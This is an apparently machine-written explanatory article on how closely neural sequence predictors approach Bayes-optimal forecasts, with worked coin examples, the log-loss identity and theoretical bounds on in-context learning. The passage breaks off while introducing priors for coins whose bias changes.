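# Do neural networks predict near-optimally, and how do they choose among statistical methods?

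## What is the best prediction that data allow?

Sequence prediction means assigning a probability, at each step of a sequence, to every item that might come next. The items may be coin throws, measurements or words. Engineers build today's language models by training neural networks on this task. Training uses a very large number of sequences and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the items that did come next receive higher probability. When the sequences come from many different sources, the network can learn to adapt to a source that was absent from its training, which no single source would have taught it to do. Its forecasts then improve as the sequence goes on, even though its weights stay fixed.

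Researchers studying this ability ask how close the forecasts are to the best that the data allow, and how one network comes to apply different statistical methods to different data when nothing in the input names the method. Answering either question requires a standard of comparison. Bayesian statistics provides one, which we can compute by hand in simple cases.

### A coin of unknown bias

A *source* is a random process that generates sequences. A coin is one of the simplest sources, because a single number, its bias θ, fixes the chance of heads on every throw. A forecaster who sees the throws but not the bias has to start from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible source before any data arrive. A set of related sources and a prior over them make up a *task family*. Bayes's rule turns the prior into the *posterior* by multiplying each source's prior probability by the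 probability with which that source produces the data seen so far, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one.

To forecast the next item $b$ after the items $x_1, \dots, x_t$, average the forecasts of all possible sources, weighted by the posterior:

$$Q_B(b \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\; P(b \mid \theta, x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The first factor is the posterior probability of source θ, and the second is that source's forecast. (If the sources form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.) The predictor that follows this formula is the *Bayes-optimal predictor*. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that this averaging is an adaptive strategy, because the weights change with every observation.

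Suppose a coin shows three heads in four throws, and suppose its bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. A coin of bias 0.8 produces that particular sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and a coin of bias 0.2 produces it with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The prior weights are equal, so the posterior odds are 16 to 1 in favor of 0.8, and the best forecast of heads is

$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2 = 0.765.$$

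Now let every bias between 0 and 1 be equally likely. Averaged over all biases, the sequence has probability $\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1/20$, and the same sequence followed by one more head has probability $\int_0^1 \theta^4(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1/30$. The forecast is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac{2}{3} = 0.667.$$

For this uniform prior the calculation always reduces to (heads + 1)/(throws + 2).

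So the same four throws have two different best forecasts, and neither equals the observed frequency of 0.75. "Optimal" always means optimal for a stated prior. Ortega and colleagues give a more extreme case. Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 with 5, but the polynomial $t^4-10t^3+35t^2-49t+24$ passes through the same four values and continues with 29. The four numbers are consistent with both continuations, and a prior that favors simple rules makes 5 the better prediction.

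More data shrink the disagreement if both priors include the true source. After 200 heads in 250 throws, the uniform prior gives 0.798 and the two-point prior gives 0.800. But the two-point prior excludes a fair coin, so its predictions for one never settle on one half, however long the sequence. Its posterior odds are 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails. After 52 heads and 48 tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.798, and eight tails in a row would then lower that to 0.202.

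### Counting the shortfall in bits

*Log loss* scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast that gives heads a probability of 0.765 has a loss of 0.39 bits if heads comes up and 2.09 bits if tails does. The total loss over a sequence is roughly the number of bits to which a compression program could shrink the sequence using these forecasts.

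Two comparisons recur in the research. *Regret* is the expected extra log loss compared with a predictor that is given the true source. The *gap to Bayes* is a trained network's expected extra loss compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor has regret, because it must infer the bias from the throws. The table shows this for the fifth throw of the coin above, assuming the bias does come from the two-point prior.

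| True bias | Posterior probability | Extra loss of forecast 0.765 | Extra loss of forecast 0.667 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16/17 | 0.005 bits | 0.063 bits |
| 0.2 | 1/17 | 1.025 bits | 0.663 bits |
| Weighted average | | 0.065 bits | 0.098 bits |

A network that had learned the uniform prior would have a gap of 0.033 bits at this point in the sequence. But if the bias is 0.2, its forecast is better than the Bayes-optimal one, because it gives heads a lower probability. The Bayes-optimal predictor does best on average over the prior, though another predictor can do better on a particular source. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, therefore warn that a measured gap can be negative when the experimenter fixes the source's parameters instead of drawing them from the prior.

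When the test sources do come from the prior, the gap cannot be negative, and it has a second reading:

$$\text{gap} = \text{regret}_{\text{network}} - \text{regret}_{\text{Bayes}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_B \,\|\, Q_{\text{network}})\big] \ge 0$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with $Q_{\text{network}}$ when the outcomes follow $Q_B$. The difference between the two losses therefore also measures how far apart the two sets of forecasts are. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the same result for whole sequences: the expected excess loss is zero only if the network's distribution over sequences is Bayes-optimal.

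These quantities are often small. With two equally likely sources, the total regret of the Bayes-optimal predictor never exceeds 1 bit, however long the sequence. With a continuous parameter such as an arbitrary bias, the total grows as half the base-2 logarithm of the number of throws, plus a constant. Feder and Urbanke compared the two Bayesian coin predictors on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8. The correct two-point prior lowered the total loss by 2.29 bits over 256 predictions, less than a hundredth of a bit per throw.

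### From counts to coefficients

Both coin calculations used the numbers of heads and tails but not their order. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the prediction, and here the two counts are sufficient. Four throws can produce 16 sequences but only five different counts of heads, so a predictor that stores the counts can discard much of the data. How much it can discard depends on the task family. Under the two-point prior, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails is enough, so two heads in two throws and three heads in four both give a forecast of 0.765. Under the uniform prior, those cases give different forecasts, 0.750 and 0.667.

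Many experiments use linear relations instead of coins. Each example pairs some input numbers with an output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The predictor must forecast the output for new inputs. *Least squares* chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the examples. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them toward zero and limits how closely they fit the noise. The *Lasso* instead penalizes the sum of their absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so suits relations in which only a few inputs matter.

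Least squares, ridge regression and the Lasso each have a place in the Bayesian picture. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) includes a task with three coefficients drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and noise with variance 0.25. For that family the posterior is also normal, and its mean is exactly the ridge solution with a penalty of 0.25, the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the coefficients. Doubling the noise variance therefore doubles the right penalty. Ridge becomes least squares as the penalty goes to zero. The Lasso fits a little less neatly, because it returns the single most probable set of coefficients under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, which differs from the posterior-weighted average. A predictor whose data may come with any amount of noise, from relations with few or many active inputs, therefore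 cannot do best by always using one of these methods with one fixed penalty.

### Weights and activations

The *transformer* is the network design behind current language models. It turns each input item, or token, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part scores how relevant the earlier positions are to each position, then averages their contents weighted by those scores. A feed-forward part then transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token. When the tokens are coin throws, attention that weights all earlier throws equally gives the share of heads. The feed-forward part then has to turn that share and the number of throws into a forecast, using a rule that depends on the prior. Feder and Urbanke propose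 this division of labor as a hypothesis.

Learning can take place in the weights or in the activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes from its current input. *Pretraining* changes the weights. Each step of the loop that Genewein and colleagues describe clears the network's memory, draws a source from the prior, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss. Because each sequence has a newly drawn source, the weights cannot store the bias of the next coin, only what all the coins have in common, for instance as the rule (heads + 1)/(throws + 2). *In-context learning* is adaptation to examples in the input while the weights stay fixed. The activations hold the counts for the current coin and are cleared before the next sequence begins.

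Researchers call this *memory-based meta-learning*, because training on many tasks teaches the network to adapt to a new one by changing only its activations. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves that the memory is necessary. Even predicting coin tosses requires it. Earlier tosses of a coin with a fixed bias don't affect later ones, but the forecast still depends on the counts of heads and tails because they are the only evidence about the bias.

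### Four meanings of "acts like a Bayes-optimal predictor"

A claim that a network acts like a Bayes-optimal predictor may be about its average loss, its prediction on each input, its behavior on data unlike the training data, or its internal computation. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

Average loss is the easiest to measure. By the identity above, if the gap between a network's average loss and the Bayes-optimal loss were exactly zero, its forecasts would also be Bayes-optimal on every sequence that the prior can produce. Measured gaps are small but not zero, and a small average gap can hide a large error on rare histories. If a network's forecast diverges from the Bayes-optimal one by 5 bits on a kind of history that occurs once in a thousand sequences, the average rises by only 0.005 bits.

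The claim that the two predictors make equal forecasts on each input is more demanding. To test it, an experimenter feeds both predictors the same sequence and compares their probabilities item by item. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* with small recurrent networks, which carry a memory state from one step to the next. Comparing only how uncertain the forecasts are is a weaker test. Agarwal and colleagues use the entropy of the forecast as their main measure of this uncertainty. A forecast of 0.765 for heads has the same entropy as a forecast of 0.235, so they acknowledge that matching entropy is not sufficient in general and also check the full distributions.

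Neither kind of agreement is much evidence of how a network will predict on unfamiliar data. Training does not directly shape a network's response to inputs that the training process never generates, so its predictions there depend on how it generalizes. Ortega and colleagues single out sequences longer than those in training as a concern. The word "optimal" can also mislead on such data. For example, a network that faithfully imitated the two-point coin predictor would swing between 0.2 and 0.8 on a fair coin. It would forecast better if it settled on 0.5, but it would then be less like the Bayes-optimal predictor for its training prior. Feder and Urbanke use this in their tests by calculating how much the Bayes-optimal predictor should lose on an altered source, then measuring whether the transformer loses the same amount.

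Equal internal computation is a separate claim about how the forecasts are produced. A lookup table with an entry for each of the 16 possible four-throw histories would match the Bayes-optimal forecast of the fifth throw exactly without updating anything. A network might also keep exact counts but convert them into forecasts slightly wrongly, leaving a measurable gap from the optimum even though its counts were correct. Feder and Urbanke accordingly say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior, and Agarwal and colleagues describe their claim as one about the function from inputs to outputs.

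Mikulik and colleagues tried to test directly whether trained networks and the Bayes-optimal predictor perform the same computation, by checking whether each could simulate the other. For one predictor to simulate another, there must be a map from the memory states of one to those of the other such that the states keep corresponding as data arrive and the outputs agree. The Bayes-optimal predictor simulated the trained networks very well. The match was less reliable in the other direction, probably because the networks kept distinctions that the forecast does not need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to one state in the Bayes-optimal predictor and perhaps to two in the network. In some tasks, the states of untrained networks corresponded to the Bayes-optimal states about as well as those of trained networks did. The researchers suspect that this is because a large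 random network leaves a distinct trace of every input history. Finding the counts in a network's activations therefore does not show that its forecasts depend on them. To show that, an experimenter would have to alter the activations and see whether the forecasts change accordingly.

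## Why should training on prediction produce a near-optimal predictor?

Training a network on log loss should produce something close to the Bayes-optimal predictor because of how the training sequences are generated, even though the training program contains no posterior and never applies Bayes's rule. Ortega and colleagues explained why in 2019 for memory-based meta-learning.

### Frequencies in the training data

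The training loop from the previous section draws a new source for each sequence and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss. The program uses the source's parameter only to generate the sequence, not to compute the loss.

If each of a million training sequences comes from a coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, about 54,400 of them begin with heads, heads, tails, heads. Coins of bias 0.8 produce 51,200 of these, and coins of bias 0.2 produce the other 3,200. The fifth throw is heads in 80 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller group, or 41,600 of the 54,400 sequences, a fraction of 0.765.

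That is the Bayes-optimal forecast from the previous section, and here it is a frequency in the training data. For any group of outcomes, the single forecast with the lowest average log loss equals the share of heads in the group, so lowering the loss pushes the network's output toward 0.765. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as filtered by Bayes's rule. Sampling has already applied the weighting by posterior probability, so the network only has to fit the resulting frequencies.

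Plain counting works for four throws, but after 100 throws there are about 10³⁰ possible histories, and hardly any of them occurs twice in training. The network then has to generalize from similar histories, and how well it generalizes depends on its design and training.

### The loss identity

The same argument, made exact for histories of any length, proves the identity from the previous section: the gap to Bayes equals the expected divergence of the network's forecasts from the Bayes-optimal ones. Let $Q_B(x)$ be the probability that the Bayes-optimal predictor gives to a whole sequence $x$. It equals the average of the probabilities under all sources, weighted by the prior:

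$$Q_B(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

The network also gives each sequence a probability, $Q_{\text{network}}(x)$, which is the product of its forecasts for the items that occurred. Its total log loss on the sequence is $-\log_2 Q_{\text{network}}(x)$. The expected loss averages this over sources and over the sequences that each source generates. Since the network's forecasts depend on the source only through the sequence, the sum over sources collapses into $Q_B$:

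$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = -\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\log_2 Q_{\text{network}}(x) = -\sum_x Q_B(x)\log_2 Q_{\text{network}}(x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\log_2 Q_B(x)$ splits the result in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \underbrace{-\sum_x Q_B(x)\log_2 Q_B(x)}_{\text{loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor}} + \underbrace{\sum_x Q_B(x)\log_2\frac{Q_B(x)}{Q_{\text{network}}(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_B\,\|\,Q_{\text{network}})}$$

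The Bayes-optimal loss depends only on the task family, so training cannot reduce it. The divergence cannot be negative, which follows from the inequality $\ln r \le r-1$ for positive $r$ by setting $r = Q_{\text{network}}(x)/Q_B(x)$ and summing over sequences. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when $r=1$, so the divergence is zero only if the two predictors agree on every sequence that the prior can produce. Therefore only the Bayes-optimal predictor minimizes the expected loss, though many different settings of the weights may produce its forecasts.

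The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence also splits into one term for each position:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_B\,\|\,Q_{\text{network}})=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_B(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q_{\text{network}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the history before position $t$, and the expectation weights each history by how often the prior produces it. Training therefore penalizes errors heavily on common histories and very little on rare ones.

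The formula for $Q_B$ also limits the regret of the Bayes-optimal predictor itself. If the sources form a list, $Q_B(x)$ is at least $P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$ for each source θ on it, so the predictor's total regret is at most $-\log_2 P(\theta)$ bits. For a source with a prior probability of one in a thousand, that is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence. The average regret per item is therefore at most 10 bits divided by the length, which falls to zero as the sequence grows.

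### What the memory has to hold

A recurrent network's forecasts can depend on the past only through its memory state. If two histories have different optimal forecasts, now or later, a network that maps both to the same state must get at least one of those forecasts wrong, and by the identity, this error adds to the gap. A network with no gap must therefore keep a sufficient statistic of the past in its memory.

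For coins with a uniform prior, there are 2,047 possible histories of up to ten throws, including the empty one, but only 66 different pairs of heads and tails counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten throws. When they projected its memory states onto two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of counts. This evidence is a picture from one small network. The theory does not predict that every network will show the same picture, because log loss does not penalize redundant states and training from another random start can lead to a different arrangement.

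The transformer has less need to compress the sequence, because its attention layers can access every earlier position at each step. Its stored activations contain the whole sequence, which is trivially a sufficient statistic. Only the list of numbers at the latest position must contain all the information required for the next forecast, and the network can recompute that list at each step.

How hard the statistic is to learn depends on the task family. In the worst case, every history needs its own forecast, and the number of histories grows exponentially with sequence length.

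### Conditions, and what fails without them

The identity holds for any predictor. To conclude that a trained network will be near-optimal, we must also assume that the network can represent the Bayes-optimal forecasts, that training reaches the minimum, and that the test tasks come from the training prior.

A network that cannot represent the optimal predictor can at best learn the closest forecasts it can represent. Suppose a predictor of the two-point coin sees only the latest throw. Its best strategy is to forecast heads with probability 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails, which gives a loss of 0.90 bits per throw. On a long sequence, a predictor that sees the full history can infer the bias almost with certainty, and the Bayes-optimal loss settles at 0.72 bits per throw. More training cannot remove the restricted predictor's excess loss of 0.18 bits per throw.

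Training can miss the minimum expected loss for two reasons. First, it minimizes the average loss on the sampled sequences, which is only an estimate of the expected loss. If training keeps reusing a small set of tasks, the predictor with the lowest training loss is the Bayes-optimal one for that set alone, a failure that a later section covers. Second, the optimizer may not find the best weights for the sampled sequences. Both problems are matters of degree, since the identity equates any excess in expected loss with an average divergence from the Bayes-optimal forecasts.

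When the test tasks come from a different prior than the training tasks, even a perfectly trained network is optimal for the training tasks rather than the test tasks. Genewein and colleagues examined whether a prefix, a short input placed before the test sequence, can correct this. They pretrained networks on coins of uniformly random bias and then optimized the prefix for new coins. For a single coin of bias 0.2, a prefix of six tuned vectors made the forecasts optimal. For an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, no prefix did, although retraining the weights could. Bayesian reasoning predicts this result, because updating a uniform prior on coin throws always gives a posterior with one peak, and the mixture requires two.

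### Language models and hidden concepts

Genewein and colleagues describe language models as implicitly meta-trained on an unknown distribution of sources, even though nobody draws a coin or a regression problem before each document in the training data. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already turned this idea into a theorem by assuming a simple form for the documents.

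In their model, each document has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual layout of a short biography. The concept fixes the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves among unobserved states and emits a token from each. The next state depends only on the current one. A biography might go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A predictor must infer the concept to predict well across several sentences, so pretraining on these documents is meta-learning with concepts as the sources.

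A prompt that lists examples is an unusual document under this model. Xie and colleagues use lines such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Every concept gives this sequence low probability, because in the imagined biographies an occupation follows the nationality, not another person's name. The loss identity averages over typical documents, so we can infer little from it alone about how a network will continue such a prompt.

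To get around this, they assume that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and ask what the exact posterior does with the prompt. After $n$ examples, the posterior weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is the ratio of their prior probabilities times $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$. Here $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood advantage of the wrong concept per example. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight vanishes exponentially. A sufficient condition for this is

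$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

for every wrong concept. The left side adds up how well each of the $k$ tokens in an example separates the two concepts. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples add terms to the left side only, which makes the condition easier to meet. Under it, the most probable completion converges to the correct one as the number of examples grows. When the concepts form a continuum and some are too similar to separate, the error still falls as the examples get longer.

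The theorem needs several further assumptions:

- A separator such as a line break marks the end of each example, and no concept makes it much more likely than another.
- Each example starts in roughly the way that text starts after a separator in pretraining.
- The prompt's concept is one of the pretraining concepts.
- Under that concept, every hidden state can follow every other with some minimum probability. This makes the odd joins in a prompt unlikely without making them impossible.

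The theorem shows that one kind of structure in documents, a mixture of hidden Markov models, is enough for in-context learning to arise, though natural text surely doesn't have that structure. The conclusion is also weaker than Bayes-optimality on prompts, because it establishes which answer gets the highest probability without specifying that probability.

Xie and colleagues also trained transformers and recurrent networks on a small artificial dataset of this kind. Both learned in context, and this depended crucially on the hidden concepts. Larger models were more accurate on prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. By the identity, equal loss means equal average divergence from the optimum on pretraining documents, so the models must have differed in how they extended their forecasts to prompts, which almost never occur in pretraining. Assuming an exact fit rules out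 such differences.

### How much pretraining is enough?

No network fits its pretraining distribution exactly, so theorists have tried to bound how far a network falls short when trained on a finite amount of data. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, ICML 2026) considers a mixture of task families, such as linear and curved relations. Each of the $N$ pretraining sequences contains $p$ examples with noisy outputs, all generated from one function $f$ in one family.

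They measure squared error instead of log loss, which makes the posterior mean of $f$ the best prediction. Given the examples $D$, the expected squared error of a prediction $M$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\mid D\big]=\big(M-\mathbb{E}[f\mid D]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)$$

Averaged over datasets, the risk is the sum of the gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor and the *posterior variance*, the uncertainty that remains after optimal use of the examples. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates the setting for log loss, where the excess loss over the Bayes-optimal predictor replaces the gap.

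Suppose we estimate the bias of the two-point coin after three heads in four throws. The posterior variance is 0.020, which is the lowest expected squared error any estimate can achieve without more throws. Estimating 0.667 instead of the posterior mean, 0.765, adds another 0.010, which more pretraining can remove.

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap for a simplified transformer with *uniform attention*, which weights all examples equally. The network turns each example into $m$ nonnegative numbers that add up to one and averages these lists. A second feed-forward network combines the average with the new input to make the prediction. The average works like a histogram with $m$ soft-edged bins. It drops the order of the examples, which carries no information in this setting. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most

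$$m^{-2a/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac{1}{N}$$

The term $m^{-2a/d}$ is the error from using a histogram at all. An example made of $d$ numbers, including its output, is a point in $d$ dimensions, and $m$ bins can divide that space into cells of width about $m^{-1/d}$. The exponent $a$, at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction changes when the examples shift slightly. Binning blurs the examples by about one cell width, which changes the prediction by about $m^{-a/d}$, and the error term is the square of that change. With $a=1$, halving the term takes twice as many bins for $d=2$ and 32 times as many for $d=10$.

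The term $m/(pN)$ is the estimation error from learning $m$ features from $pN$ examples in total. A larger network therefore lowers the histogram error but raises the estimation error. At the network size that best balances the two, their sum shrinks as $(pN)^{-2a/(d+2a)}$. For $a=1$ and $d=10$, halving the sum requires 64 times as many examples.

The term $1/N$ depends only on the number of pretraining sequences, each of which contributes one task. Longer sequences give more information about each task but no information about tasks that were never drawn, so for a fixed $N$ the bound cannot fall below this term. The exponents do not depend on the length $p$, because the network always works with an average of fixed size.

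The smoothness condition behind the bound is somewhat doubtful when the prior contains a few sharply separated sources. It requires that changing one of $k$ examples move the prediction by at most a constant divided by $k$. The two-point coin illustrates the problem, though it lies outside the regression setting. With 50 heads and 50 tails the forecast is 0.5, and turning one tail into a head moves it to 0.765. To allow such jumps, the constant would have to grow in proportion to the number of throws. Near-ties are rare in long sequences, but the condition has to hold for all sequences. A predictor that switches between methods may have the same problem.

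Wakayama and Suzuki also trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on a mixture of linear and nonlinear relations whose Bayes-optimal predictions they could compute. The gap generally shrank as they increased the number of sequences or their length. A formula with both $pN$ and $N$ accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the gap, compared with 3 percent for a formula with $N$ alone and 2 percent for one with $p$ alone. The comparison favors the combined formula, because the pooled results varied both quantities and that formula has more adjustable parameters. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support for the general trend but not for the exact exponents. The trend is still informative because these networks used ordinary attention, which the theorem does not cover.

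### Working out the family before the function

The posterior variance contains two kinds of uncertainty, about which task family produced the data and about which function within it. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the uncertainty about the family disappears quickly. After $k$ examples, the posterior variance is at most

$$\text{minimax risk of the true family}+5B^2\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\,e^{-Dk/2}+(T-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right)$$

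The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error that any predictor designed for the true family alone could achieve. $B$ limits the size of the function values, $w$ is the prior probability of the true family, and $T$ is the number of families. $D$ is the average evidence, in natural-log units, that each example supplies against the closest wrong family. $C$ also depends on $D$ and shrinks when individual examples are more erratic.

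Suppose the true family has a prior probability of 0.1 and each example supplies half a unit of evidence. The factor $\frac{1-w}{w}e^{-Dk/2}$ is then 0.06 after 20 examples and 0.0004 after 40. The error in estimating the coefficients of a linear relation only roughly halves between 20 and 40 examples. A Bayes-optimal predictor therefore behaves almost as if it had been built for the right family well before it has estimated the function accurately. In the experiment with two families, about three examples were often enough to identify the right one. In a harder test with three families, more noise slowed the identification.

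This result describes the Bayes-optimal predictor and holds for any network design, but it applies to a trained network only when the gap is small. It also assumes that every example, whatever came before it, supplies on average at least $D$ units of evidence against each wrong family. This assumption fails when a wrong family contains the true function. For example, quadratic relations with arbitrary curvature include straight lines. If the true relation is linear, then once the examples show that the curvature is close to zero, the two families give nearly the same predictions, and further examples barely separate them. The odds in favor of the linear family then grow only about as fast as the square root of the number of examples. This does little harm to prediction, since the two families' predictions differ so little by then.

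Their last theorem covers test inputs that follow a different distribution from the training inputs, while the tasks and the noise stay the same. The gap then changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the old and new sequences, which is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant is larger for networks whose outputs change sharply with small changes in the input. The posterior variance takes its value under the new inputs, with no added penalty.

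### Ordinary attention and unknown smoothness

Wakayama and Suzuki could not extend their bound to standard softmax attention because it computes its weights from the input. In independent work, *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that transformers with softmax attention, at least three layers and at least one attention head per layer can approximate the posterior mean as closely as desired. However, Ma, Wang and Samworth show only that a large enough network with enough pretraining data will succeed, whereas Wakayama and Suzuki show how the gap depends on $N$ and $p$.

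Ma and colleagues use tasks whose functions range from smooth to rough, and the input doesn't state how smooth each one is. Smoother functions can be learned from fewer examples. To cut the squared error to a tenth for a function of one variable, the best methods need about 32 times as many examples if the function has one bounded derivative, and about 18 times as many if it has two. A statistician would normally tune a method to the assumed smoothness. Ma and colleagues prove that one pretrained transformer achieves the best possible rate of learning at every level of smoothness in its pretraining prior. The result extends to functions that depend on only a few unknown combinations of the inputs.

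The proof treats the network as an approximation to the posterior mean, in contrast to a 2023 pretraining analysis by Bai and colleagues, which compared networks directly with the true function. The central inequality bounds the error on test tasks, over and above the noise, by

$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\cdot\text{gap}}\;+\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{posterior mean}-\text{true function})^2\big]$$

$R$ limits the function values, and the gap is measured on the pretraining distribution. $\chi^2$ measures how far the test tasks depart from the pretraining tasks, and is zero when the two distributions match. If the test tasks all come from one kind that made up 1 percent of pretraining and overlaps with no other kind, $\chi^2+1$ equals 100. After the square root, this multiplies the bound by 10, and a gap 100 times smaller would cancel the increase. Enough pretraining can therefore offset a finite shift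 in the tasks. If pretraining could never have produced the test tasks, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

The rest of the bound is the posterior mean's own error, which sets the final rate of learning. Ma and colleagues also prove that no method could have a faster rate on the test tasks, even given their full distribution. In their experiments, a transformer's error fell as the functions became smoother and changed little when the test distribution shifted.

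Good performance on average over tasks is still a weaker guarantee than good performance on each task. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference for a transformer pretrained on simulated datasets to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, together with a confidence region. The number of pretraining datasets has to grow roughly as the square of the prior's complexity for guarantees that hold for most populations, but exponentially for guarantees about one fixed population. A likely reason is that the neighborhood of any single population holds a tiny share of a complex prior's probability, so a network can make large errors there while barely raising its average loss.

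### Whether gradient descent finds the minimum

All these guarantees assume that optimization succeeds. Wakayama and Suzuki, like Ma and colleagues, analyze the network that exactly minimizes the training loss within its class. Yan and colleagues require only that the training loss come within a small tolerance of the lowest value any network in the class could reach. Wakayama and Suzuki also restrict the size of the weights in ways that ordinary training does not enforce. Ortega and colleagues acknowledged early on that it is "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimizer.

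Gradient descent may fail to reach the optimal predictor because it adjusts weights rather than forecasts. Log loss is a convex function of the forecasts, so a procedure that could adjust each forecast directly would move downhill to the Bayes-optimal one. But each weight affects the forecasts for many histories at once through several nonlinear layers, and the loss as a function of the weights can have plateaus and poor local minima. None of the theorems above shows that gradient descent will get past them or bounds the number of steps it would need. A flat loss curve is weak evidence of success when the minimum loss is unknown, as it usually is for natural text.

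Some theorists study the training process in much simpler problems. *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a gradient-flow analysis, which idealizes training as continuous motion down the slope of the loss, to the in-context estimation of a mean. When experimenters choose the prior themselves and can compute the Bayes-optimal loss, they can measure more directly how far the network's loss exceeds it. This gap includes every shortfall, whether from the network's capacity, the amount of data or the optimizer.

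## How close do trained networks come when the optimum can be computed?

Since 2020, the gap between networks and the Bayes-optimal predictor has been negligible for coin flips and other simple sources. Newer experiments therefore use harder sources, where the predictor has to detect hidden changes, apply evidence from one part of the source to another, or infer which task family produced the data. Networks also come close to optimal on these sources, but only with enough layers and training, and the gap is often largest partway through a sequence.

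### Simple sources and slot machines

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted a series of 20 independent coin throws, throws of a three-sided die, or draws from an exponential or a normal distribution. The other four were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying both against playing the one that looks better. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what their memory keeps.

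For the prediction tasks, the researchers fed 500 sequences to the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor and added up the divergence between their forecasts over the 20 steps. For the bandit problems, they compared rewards instead of choices, because a bandit problem can have several optimal strategies. On every task, they found the trained networks almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Ten training runs from different random starts behaved differently at first and then converged on the same forecasts. When the researchers replaced the recurrent memory with a short window of recent observations, performance dropped sharply.

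To test whether each predictor could simulate the other, the researchers trained a small network to translate between their memory states. They first reduced a network's 64 memory values to the two or three directions in which they varied most, matching the number of dimensions in the optimal predictor's sufficient statistic. In the prediction tasks, those directions held 88 to 97 percent of the variation in trained networks and 93 to 98 percent in untrained ones, so the memory's apparent simplicity did not come from training.

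The networks simulated the Bayes-optimal predictor less reliably than it simulated them, and redundant detail in their memory may not be the only reason. To place an optimal state inside a network, the researchers filled in the main directions and set the others to their average values, which erased anything the network had stored in the others.

### Coins that change without notice

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* makes the coin harder to predict by dividing each sequence of 256 throws into segments, each with its own bias. The predictor sees only the throws, not where the segments begin. If it counts from the beginning of the sequence, it adapts slowly after a change, but if it resets its counts too readily, it discards good evidence. The optimal predictor considers every possible division into segments and weights each by its posterior probability. There are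 2²⁵⁵ ways to divide 256 throws, so exact calculation is practical only for certain priors over the switching times.

The researchers used two such priors:

- In the *halving prior*, a fair coin flip decides whether the bias changes at the midpoint of the sequence. If it does, the same procedure applies to each half, and so on, which gives four changes on average. An algorithm called Partition Tree Weighting computes the optimal forecasts.
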